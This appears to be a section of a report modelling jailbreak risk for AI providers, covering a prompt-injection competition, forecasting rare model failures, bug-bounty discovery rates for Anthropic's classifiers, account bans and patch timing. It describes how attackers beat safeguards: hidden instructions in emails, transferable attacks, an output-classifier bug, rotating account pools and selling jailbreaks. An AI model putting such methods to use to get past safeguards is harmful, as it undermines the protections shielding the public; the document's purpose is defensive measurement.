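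The best recent data on effort and overlap come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads. The success rates don't apply directly to real jailbreaking attempts, because jailbreaking is a different kind of attack and the participants knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would.

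About 50 participants made roughly 88% of the attempts, or about 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414. About 50 participants also had about 88% of the successes. If these were the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and most of their lead came from making more attempts. A modeller who gave everyone the same number of attempts would then be badly wrong, even if everyone were equally skilled.

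Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, which fits the rule that expected successes equal attempts times an average success rate. But the curves for several models became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found effective strategies during that stretch and reused them. The competition provides little evidence about how success grows with the number of people, because most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers.

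The competition also gives some evidence of shared weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios each. Four of these groups each came from a single participant, and the largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Weaknesses were also shared across companies. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Transfer in the other direction was rare, and none of the collected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One unusually good attacker can therefore expose a weakness that many people could use against many models.

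Other evidence about attacker skill is mixed. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports a hacking competition where roughly a third of the players solved everything and many solved very little, so an average would describe few of them well. Because 72 people solved all 11 challenges, the results can't show how much better the best of those 72 were than the others. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, and argues that users don't get past a certain level of complexity. That would fit a skill distribution whose tail has an upper limit. However, a simple prompt can take great skill to find, and data from real users may include very few of the most capable attackers.

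None of these data sets is large enough to determine the shape of the tail. The top 5% of Gray Swan's 464 participants, for example, is only 23 people. Until someone collects far more data, a modeller should calculate results for both an exponential and a heavy tail.

### Forecasting from a small test

A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by studying queries instead of people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to use a small test to predict how a model will respond to a very large number of queries. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails in testing usually still has a small chance of working, and a count of failures does not show how large that chance is.

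Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for n queries. If each attacker sends one query, these also measure the risk from a population of n attackers.

| Measure | Definition | Meaning for n attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest of p₁, …, pₙ | The best attacker's chance per attempt |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries with p above a threshold τ | The share of attackers whose query works reliably |
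| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | The chance that anyone succeeds |

Suppose 999 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding and one has a 50% chance. The worst-query risk is 50%, the behaviour frequency above a threshold of 10% is one in 1,000, and the aggregate risk is 82%. Without the skilled attacker, the aggregate risk would still be 63%, even though each query would have only a 0.1% chance of working.

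All three measures depend on the highest elicitation probabilities, most of which a small test will miss. The Gumbel-tail method estimates them in five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
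5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The predicted highest score among n queries is −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 3 turns it back into a probability.

For example, suppose the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.01%. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line in step 4 is straight, −ln p falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The predicted worst-query risk is 0.2% for 10,000 queries, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

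The method takes its name from the Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of many independent draws can approach. If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the line in step 4 is nearly straight. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption by analogy with the regular way language models improve with training, so it has to be tested.

To test it, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They compared it with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

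| Test | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a provider to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The Gumbel-tail method made fewer underestimates, but some of its errors were very large. Across all tests of worst-query risk, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the rest must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000.

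Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this quickly, but it misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to measure harmful answers of any wording by a factor of 10 to 20. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where such answers are more common, and then correct for the difference. This requires access to the model's internal workings, so providers can use it more easily than outsiders. Their results also predicted the worst-query risk for unseen queries well, but this was a fairly easy test because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the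 test set, and rewordings of the same query could appear in both.

### When the test misses the best attackers

Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt. The queries all came from the same source, and none depended on the model's earlier answers. A real attacker who receives a refusal can change approach, so later queries may be more dangerous than earlier ones. Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating the forecast during deployment, which would let a provider notice such a change, though perhaps only after some attacks had worked.

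The assumption that test queries resemble later ones seems reasonable for ordinary users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with new OpenAI models and counted unwanted answers. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the real system. Changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

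Attackers are much harder to sample. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, so if one conversation in a million came from a serious attacker, it would have included about one such conversation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of simulation becomes less informative as events become rarer. It also notes that automated red teaming finds severe failures but doesn't show how likely they are. The paper's estimates for 12 models varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts.

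*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the error of the Gumbel-tail method into several parts. Random noise usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of query missing from the test makes it too low, possibly by a large amount.

They then tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, measuring the chance that an answer began with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These tests used only 44 prompts, so the "tail" of ten was almost a quarter of the sample. With 5,000 prompts, the forecasts for four out of five other measures were too high on average. The method can therefore fail badly when the test is small, but it doesn't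 always underestimate.

Schwarzer and Niekum also propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to predict. In a game where users tried to extract a secret password from a small model, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. They haven't tested the method on the largest models.

Suppose one attacker in 10,000 is an expert. A test with 100 randomly chosen attackers has a 1% chance of including an expert, but a population of 100,000 has about ten. Collecting more queries from ordinary attackers won't fix this, so the provider should test experts separately and combine their risk with the forecast for everyone else. If the ordinary attackers have a 20% chance of at least one success and each of the ten experts has a 5% chance, the combined chance is 52% if all the outcomes are independent. If the experts all depend on the same weakness and succeed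 or fail together, independently of the ordinary attackers, the combined chance is 24%.

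## Estimating the discovery rate from bounties and red teams

A forecast from a fixed set of queries misses attackers who change their approach after each refusal. A provider can observe such adaptive attackers by running a bug bounty. It can then estimate a discovery rate by dividing the number of jailbreaks reported by roughly how many hours the participants spent. If bounty hunters find one jailbreak per 1,000 hours and real attackers spend 10,000 hours a month, a modeller would expect ten a month, provided that the two groups are alike.

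### Who takes part and what they earn

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype of their classifiers in a two-month bounty, reported in January 2025. They recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 of 800 applicants based on their available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Only 183 became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. A provider has good reason to screen for ethics, but this excludes the kind of people whose behaviour it wants to predict.

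Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten questions they got the model to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. The programme paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The choice of questions mattered a lot, since only four reports answered the hardest one and more than 30 answered the easiest.

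One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let the model write up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because the classifier had worked. Excluding it makes sense in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker would use the error, so a modeller who wants to predict breaches should count it.

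The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so its result applies to a much stricter defence than most users would tolerate in a commercial product.

### What zero finds can rule out

Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't mean that the discovery rate is zero. If finds occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the number in H hours follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The chance of seeing none is:

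e^(−λH)

The probability of no finds in H hours, e^(−λH), falls to 5% when λH is about 3. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as one find per 1,570 hours or so. At that rate, 1,000 attackers who spent ten hours each would find about six universal jailbreaks in total.

The number of hours is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs by counting the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then calibrated it against participants' reports. Their 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The limit is one find per 1,080 hours at the low end and one per 2,480 at the high end. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, so the true rate could be higher. Counting the software error as a find changes the limit to one per 850 hours. Here and below, limits for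 one or more finds come from two-sided 95% intervals.

By the same formula, showing that attackers find fewer than one jailbreak per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of testing in which no one finds one. That is more than six times what this bounty achieved, and at $20 an hour it would cost about $600,000.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues let anyone attack a version of the system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last question.

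| What counts as a find | Finds | Hours per find | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | 660 to 146,000 |
| A universal or borderline jailbreak | 2 | 1,850 | 510 to 15,300 |
| Detailed answers to all eight questions by any means | 4 | 925 | 360 to 3,400 |

Which row to use depends on the harm. Someone who needs answers for one project can use any of the four methods, but the first row suits a jailbreak that its finder publishes, because others can easily copy a method only if it works with few changes.

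If this system and the prototype had the same discovery rate, a single universal jailbreak found across the two tests would have had a 44% chance of occurring in the demonstration. Finding one in the demonstration and none in the prototype test therefore doesn't show that this system was weaker.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that each of the four successful participants needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and 50 on average. Together they account for about 200 of the 3,700 hours, and participants who did not succeed account for the other 95%. The 50-hour average covers only successful participants, so a model of a whole population should use the 925 hours that the group spent per success. Using 50 instead would overstate the discovery rate about 18-fold.

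Four of the 339 people succeeded, which is 1.2%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 3%. The 339 are only those who got past the first question, so the share among everybody who tried was presumably lower.

All four successes came on the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Part of the delay may reflect the prize money, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, but early successes are unlikely anyway when the task takes at least 33 hours. The constant rate in the Poisson formula therefore describes one person's search poorly. With the same total of 10,000 hours, a thousand people who each give up after ten hours might find nothing, while 200 people who each persist for 50 hours might find several jailbreaks. A model therefore needs an estimate of how long attackers persist as well as how many hours they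 spend in total.

### Comparing four designs

A follow-up from Anthropic, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), reports bounty results for four designs. The oldest has one classifier for requests and another for answers. The second uses an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. The third has two stages and saves compute by sending only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more of it. The fourth replaces the first stage with a check on the model's internal activity, which takes even less compute.

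The main measure is the number of high-risk finds. A find is high-risk if it produces answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's counts. The oldest design had 13 high-risk finds, so the lower limit of its interval is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 13 or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 13 or fewer.

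| Design | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per thousand queries (95% interval) | Universal jailbreaks | Reported time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0 | 33 hours on average for the high-risk finds |
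| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0 | 30 hours for the only high-risk find |

The exchange classifier's rate is about half that of the oldest design, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the two designs were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 finds about 25% of the time. Detecting a real halving of the rate with 80% probability would take about 2.1 million queries for each design.

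Pooling the three newer designs gives 8 finds in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. If the rates were equal, a difference at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur only about 4.5% of the time, so the measured rate probably did improve somewhat. But Anthropic changed the rules for the last two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, which should have made finds easier. It also raised the top prize to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Someone with a method that answered six of the eight may have had less reason to report it, which would lower the count without making the system safer.

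Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs, but this is stronger evidence for the two-stage design, which was tested with more queries. Its 569,000 queries give an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 190,000 queries, compared with one per 66,000 from the final design's 198,000 queries. The final design's estimated 1,736 hours of testing rule out only rates above one per 580 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call these the strongest results in their paper. That is true of the measured rates, but the test was too small to show that the final design is harder to break than the two-stage one.

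Discovery times are even harder to compare. The final design's only high-risk find took 30 hours, longer than the quickest find for any other design, but the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find even when the safeguards are equally strong. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that measures like this depend heavily on the amount of testing, so they prefer the rate per query.

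The evidence on cost is much clearer. The final design adds 3.5% as much computing as the oldest one did, and in a month-long trial it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In the contest model, this lowers c, the cost of a unit of defence, so the provider can afford stronger safeguards even if this design is no harder to break than the previous one.

### Experts outside the bounty

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The limit of one per 190,000 queries applies only to the bounty's participants, because a statistical interval can't account for people who didn't take part.

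A small amount of expert effort can change a test's result. If an expert finds a universal jailbreak every ten hours on average and ordinary bounty hunters never find one, adding 100 expert hours to 4,720 ordinary hours would raise the expected number of universal jailbreaks found from zero to ten.

Pay helps explain why such people may stay away. Anthropic calculated that its top bounty, then $26,000, would pay a skilled red-teamer $520 an hour, assuming they found a good universal jailbreak in about 50 hours. The public demonstration paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour. Someone who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere would join for the money only if they expected to win the full $26,000 within 260 hours.

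The UK government's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The harder of the two tests that Davies compared took the expert more than seven hours, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

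The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). It attributes differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A modeller therefore can't apply a discovery rate from one company's model to another's, or assume that a more capable successor will resist attack better.

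The newer tests by Timm and colleagues, from July 2026, found enough universal jailbreaks to tell some models apart. Random search found 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5. The 95% intervals for the share of combinations that worked, 1.1% to 2.8% and 5.0% to 8.0%, don't overlap. The tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the true shares could still be as high as 0.3% for random combinations and 0.6% for expert ones.

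*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a summary of the same tests, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of these two models would likely cost at least about $14,000, if one exists and the attacker searches the way the testers did. According to the summary, such figures measure how hard an attack is to find with the testers' own tools and are not market prices. The testers held back some attacks and left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, so a better-equipped attacker could pay less.

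These tests also show roughly how much expertise matters. The share of combinations that worked was 12 times as high for experts on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini, where it rose from 1.8% to 46%. A modeller who only has data from unskilled attackers could try multiplying their rate by 10 to 25 to represent experts. This doesn't work for the two stronger models, because unskilled attackers had no successes against them and the ratio can't be estimated.

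### Learning, automation and secrecy

Discovery rates can rise as attackers learn. In its 2025 report, Anthropic pointed out that few models had classifiers like these at the time, and that attackers would probably develop techniques for them while defenders improved too. A test with no finds in 4,720 hours is compatible with an expected three finds in that time, whether expected finds grow in proportion to the hours spent or with their square. Over the next 4,720 hours, we would then expect three more finds in the first case and nine more in the second. A provider can check for a rising rate by plotting finds against accumulated hours, but needs more than one or two finds to see a curve.

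Automation makes attackers' effort harder to measure. In the test of the final design, participants sent about 114 queries per hour, which suggests that programs wrote or sent many of them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers took about 660,000 queries and $330 to succeed. Rates per hour, per query and per dollar can therefore give very different forecasts for the same attackers. Hours suit hobbyists, who have limited free time. Queries make more sense if bans are the main obstacle, and dollars if attacks are mostly automated.

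Bounty hunters can also fail far more often than ordinary users could. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for something else. The classifiers must therefore have refused more than 34,000 of the 695,000 queries sent to the oldest design. On ordinary accounts, that many refusals could have led to bans long before some of the discoveries.

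Some people who find a jailbreak never report it. If a quarter of finders report, 13 reports mean 52 finds, and the true discovery rate is four times the reported one. The share who report probably depends on the prize, because a finder can also use the jailbreak, sell it or keep it for later. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks, partly to learn whether jailbreaks sell for more there than its bounty pays.

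Other features of these tests help the attackers, which tends to make the measured rate too high. In the demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, and those who succeeded on the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Someone trying to make a real weapon would instead have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the demonstration's classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have patched them.

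The payment rules can cause a bounty to understate what an attacker could achieve. Participants in the demonstration typically moved on once an answer passed. On the eighth question, where the pass mark was 5, passing answers averaged 5.0, while an unguarded model scored 7.2. A real attacker would have reason to continue, so a method that only just passed in a bounty could become more useful with further work.

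No single correction accounts well for all these biases. Besides treating experts separately, a modeller can vary the assumed share of discoveries that people report and how many attempts attackers can make despite bans.

### Using the rate in a forecast

If attackers spend 10,000 hours a month and find universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours, the expected number of finds is 2.7 a month, and the chance of at least one is 93%. But the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.07 to 15, so the chance of at least one could be from 7% to almost 100%. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty from the small number of finds in the demonstration and don't account for the biases above.

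With one discovery, the upper limit of the rate is about 220 times the lower limit. The ratio falls to about 30 with two discoveries, 9 with four and 3 with 13. A provider that ends its test at the first universal jailbreak therefore misses the cheapest improvement to its estimate. It would learn more by continuing to pay for new jailbreaks against the same version, in a test environment where leaving the first one unpatched puts nobody at risk.

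## Adding bans, patching and the sharing of jailbreaks

Outside a test, the provider can ban an account after a few failed attacks and patch jailbreaks it learns about.

### What bans do to an attacker

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b. An attempt can end in success, in a ban, or in a failure that the provider lets pass, after which the attacker tries again. Only the first two end the search, so the chance of success before a ban is:

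p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.1% and b = 5%, an account has about a 2% chance of succeeding before it is banned. An attacker who opens a new account after every ban needs about 51 accounts per success.

| Chance of a ban after each failure, b | Chance of success per account | Accounts per success | Cost at $1 an account | Cost at $100 an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 11 | $11 | $1,100 |
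| 5% | 2.0% | 51 | $51 | $5,100 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 201 | $201 | $20,100 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

At b = 5%, an account lasts about 20 attempts. The attacker still needs 1,000 attempts per success, as they would without bans, but now has to spread them across 51 accounts. Bans therefore make each attempt more expensive without making the model harder to break. They do less against someone who already has a working method, because that person rarely fails.

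To stop that person, the provider also has to detect successful attempts. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon. If each answer carries a 2% chance that later monitoring leads to a ban, an account has a 36% chance of surviving 50 answers. At 5% per answer, that falls to 8%.

### The price of an account

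Identity checks raise the price of an account because the attacker needs a new identity, or a convincing fake, after each ban. The Frontier Model Forum says these checks can make it harder to create multiple accounts, especially where a provider offers a model with reduced safeguards, but that users give up some privacy.

Organised groups can often replace the accounts they lose to bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another group tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then scaled up the few that worked. At b = 5%, a group running such a test would lose about 600 accounts. These groups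 wanted training data rather than help with weapons, but they had to get past the same account controls.

Several people can also use one account. Anthropic investigated one that belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Criminals have also used access keys stolen from legitimate customers, in one case for about three weeks. Identity checks on new accounts wouldn't have stopped them.

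Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together. If every ban also removed nine linked accounts, an attacker at b = 5% would lose about 500 accounts per success instead of 50. Anthropic can also wait until it sees signs of abuse before demanding proof of identity, which spares most ordinary users the check.

Some attackers who meet strong safeguards switch to other models. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract Claude Fable 5's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards its staff judged weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

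These reports can't provide a value for b because they describe only attackers whom the companies caught. Even Anthropic's detailed study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity has this limitation. A provider could estimate b by having testers attack from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many of their failed attempts don't lead to a ban.

### Why providers can't ban everyone who looks suspicious

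Raising b from 5% to 10% halves an attacker's chance of success per account to 1%. But if the provider does this by acting on weaker evidence, it also bans more innocent people.

Anthropic's appeal figures suggest that mistaken bans may have become more common as bans increased. Anthropic reports that about 3.3% of appeals succeeded in the second half of 2025. Based on the counts in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the share was 10.6% in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic banned roughly eight times as many accounts. More generous reviews could also explain the rise. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in either period. If mistakes were as common among the bans nobody appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in the first half of 2026. This estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

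Banning accounts only after several flags can greatly reduce wrongful bans. Suppose monitoring flags 5% of failed jailbreaks and one harmless message in 100,000, and the provider bans an account at the first flag. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 messages has a 1% chance of a ban. Now suppose the provider makes its monitoring three times as likely to flag both failed jailbreaks and harmless messages, but bans only at the third flag. The attacker's chance of success before a ban stays at about 2%, while the ordinary user's chance of a ban falls to about four in a million.

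That calculation assumes false flags occur at random. A virologist or a security tester may trigger them every week through legitimate work and soon reach three. This is one reason to treat such users separately, as Anthropic does by vetting some customers and exempting them from its real-time classifiers. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations among its reasons for bans, but doesn't give a number.

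### How often a jailbreak is open

Suppose n people search for jailbreaks, each finds them at rate λ, and each jailbreak works for an average time τ before a patch closes it. New jailbreaks then appear at rate nλ, and the average number open at any moment is nλτ. If the finds are independent, the chance that at least one is open is:

1 − exp(−nλτ)

The table assumes that each person finds 0.001 jailbreaks a month. At the rate measured in Anthropic's public demonstration, this would take about 3.7 hours of searching a month.

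| Searchers | Open for one day on average | Open for ten days | Open for one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 28% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 96% | Over 99.99% |

If the number of searchers grows tenfold, the provider has to patch ten times as fast to keep the same chance.

These figures are for a random moment, but attackers can wait. With 1,000 searchers and one-day patches, a jailbreak is open only 3% of the time, but there is a 95% chance that at least one will appear within three months. Someone who checks every day will probably get a single answer if finders publish their jailbreaks, but almost certainly won't find one jailbreak that works for a month. Fast patching therefore protects much better against long projects than against short ones.

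In its May 2025 report, Anthropic predicted that highly effective public universal jailbreaks for its weapons safeguards would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That corresponds to an nλτ of at most 0.11 to 0.22. Under this prediction, a new jailbreak could appear about every five to nine days if each lasted one day, but only about every 45 to 95 days if each lasted ten. The prediction was a judgement, and Anthropic gave no values for n, λ or τ.

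Some jailbreaks arise without anyone searching for them. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers work perfectly. When Anthropic's output classifiers fail and harmful answers get through, Anthropic treats that period as somewhat worse than an open universal jailbreak. A modeller should add such periods separately, since they don't depend on the number of attackers.

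The average τ also combines jailbreaks that the provider knows about with secret ones, which can stay open much longer. Suppose the provider learns of 90% of jailbreaks at once and patches them in a day, while the other 10% stay secret and work for 60 days. The average is then 6.9 days, and secret jailbreaks account for 87% of the total open time. Cutting the patching time from a day to an hour would lower the average only to 6.0 days, while halving the share that stays secret would lower it to about 4.0.

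### How fast providers can patch

Research on fast patching began with simple attacks on models that are now old. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested five ways to update a model's defences after seeing a few examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. The best method used a language model to write 1,000 variations on the examples of each strategy, then trained an input classifier on them. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of new variants by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit depended on the variations. Without them, about 12% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 1.3% with them.

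Peng and colleagues wrote the new variants in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when attackers study the patched system and look for a way round it. They also assumed that the provider could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. They caution that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause substantial harm.

Anthropic tried the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It split them by date, trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deployment could take days. Anthropic expected adjustments to its classifiers to take one to ten days in many cases, and fixes for fundamental weaknesses to take weeks to months. Most of τ may therefore come from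 steps other than training.

The later prompts came from people attacking the old classifier, so this test also leaves out attackers who adapt to the patch. The patch raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on additional harmless biology questions could probably reduce this.

Newer evidence comes from a product in daily use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the safety classifier of the Chinese security company Sangfor. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, check them and retrain the classifier. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The shorter time includes about two hours in which staff confirm the threat and prepare examples of it. Between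 April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

The harmless examples seem to matter a great deal. Before one update, the classifier wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play conversations in the test. Afterwards it flagged fewer than 2%, and it detected harmful ones at least as well as before. A patch can therefore make a system both safer and less annoying to use if the old version reacted to the form of a request instead of its content.

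Sangfor's 24 hours are only part of τ, because they exclude the time an attack works before anyone notices it. Sangfor's system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks spread over a long conversation. Detection can also fail completely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) introduced a classifier that needs a median of only two update steps to reach its best defence against a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on six threats, its detector missed two of them entirely because the harmful messages looked like ordinary text, so quick updates didn't help against those two.

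Robustness can also fall after a patch. When Sangfor's classifier learned to recognise one kind of misinformation, its score on an unrelated attack that used mathematical symbols fell from 78 to 71 out of 100. The drop lasted until a later update addressed that attack directly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise found that robustness can rise or fall from one version to the next. Anthropic expected its patches to improve robustness over time because defences against one kind of jailbreak often work against others. A modeller shouldn't assume this, but can test it by checking whether λ falls after each patch.

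### Publishing, selling or reporting a jailbreak

How many attackers benefit from a jailbreak depends on whether its finder shares it. Publishing it gives every reader much of the best attacker's skill, although copying it can still take work. In Anthropic's public demonstration, people who already had answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. Publication also alerts the provider. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that automatically collects newly published jailbreak strategies, perhaps weekly or monthly. A weekly search would find a new strategy three or four days after publication, on average.

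The table compares four choices, using invented numbers.

| What the finder does | Attackers who get it | Days until a patch | Total attacker-days | Attackers with 30 days of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes it | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Sells it privately | 10 | 60 | 600 | 10 |
| Keeps it for personal use | 1 | 180 | 180 | 1 |
| Reports it to the provider | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing a jailbreak does the most damage when attackers can do the harm quickly, as with fraud. For a project that takes a month, private sale is worse, because the provider patches a published jailbreak before anyone can finish. This depends entirely on how quickly the provider patches. If it took 30 days to close the published jailbreak, 1,000 attackers would have enough time.

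Anthropic considered public jailbreaks the main threat and private sales less likely. A seller would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online, and then sell it only to buyers who keep it secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain with more buyers. If each buyer has a 5% chance of leaking the jailbreak in a given month, the chance that at least one of ten buyers leaks it that month is about 40%. Buyers also risk detection when they buy it.

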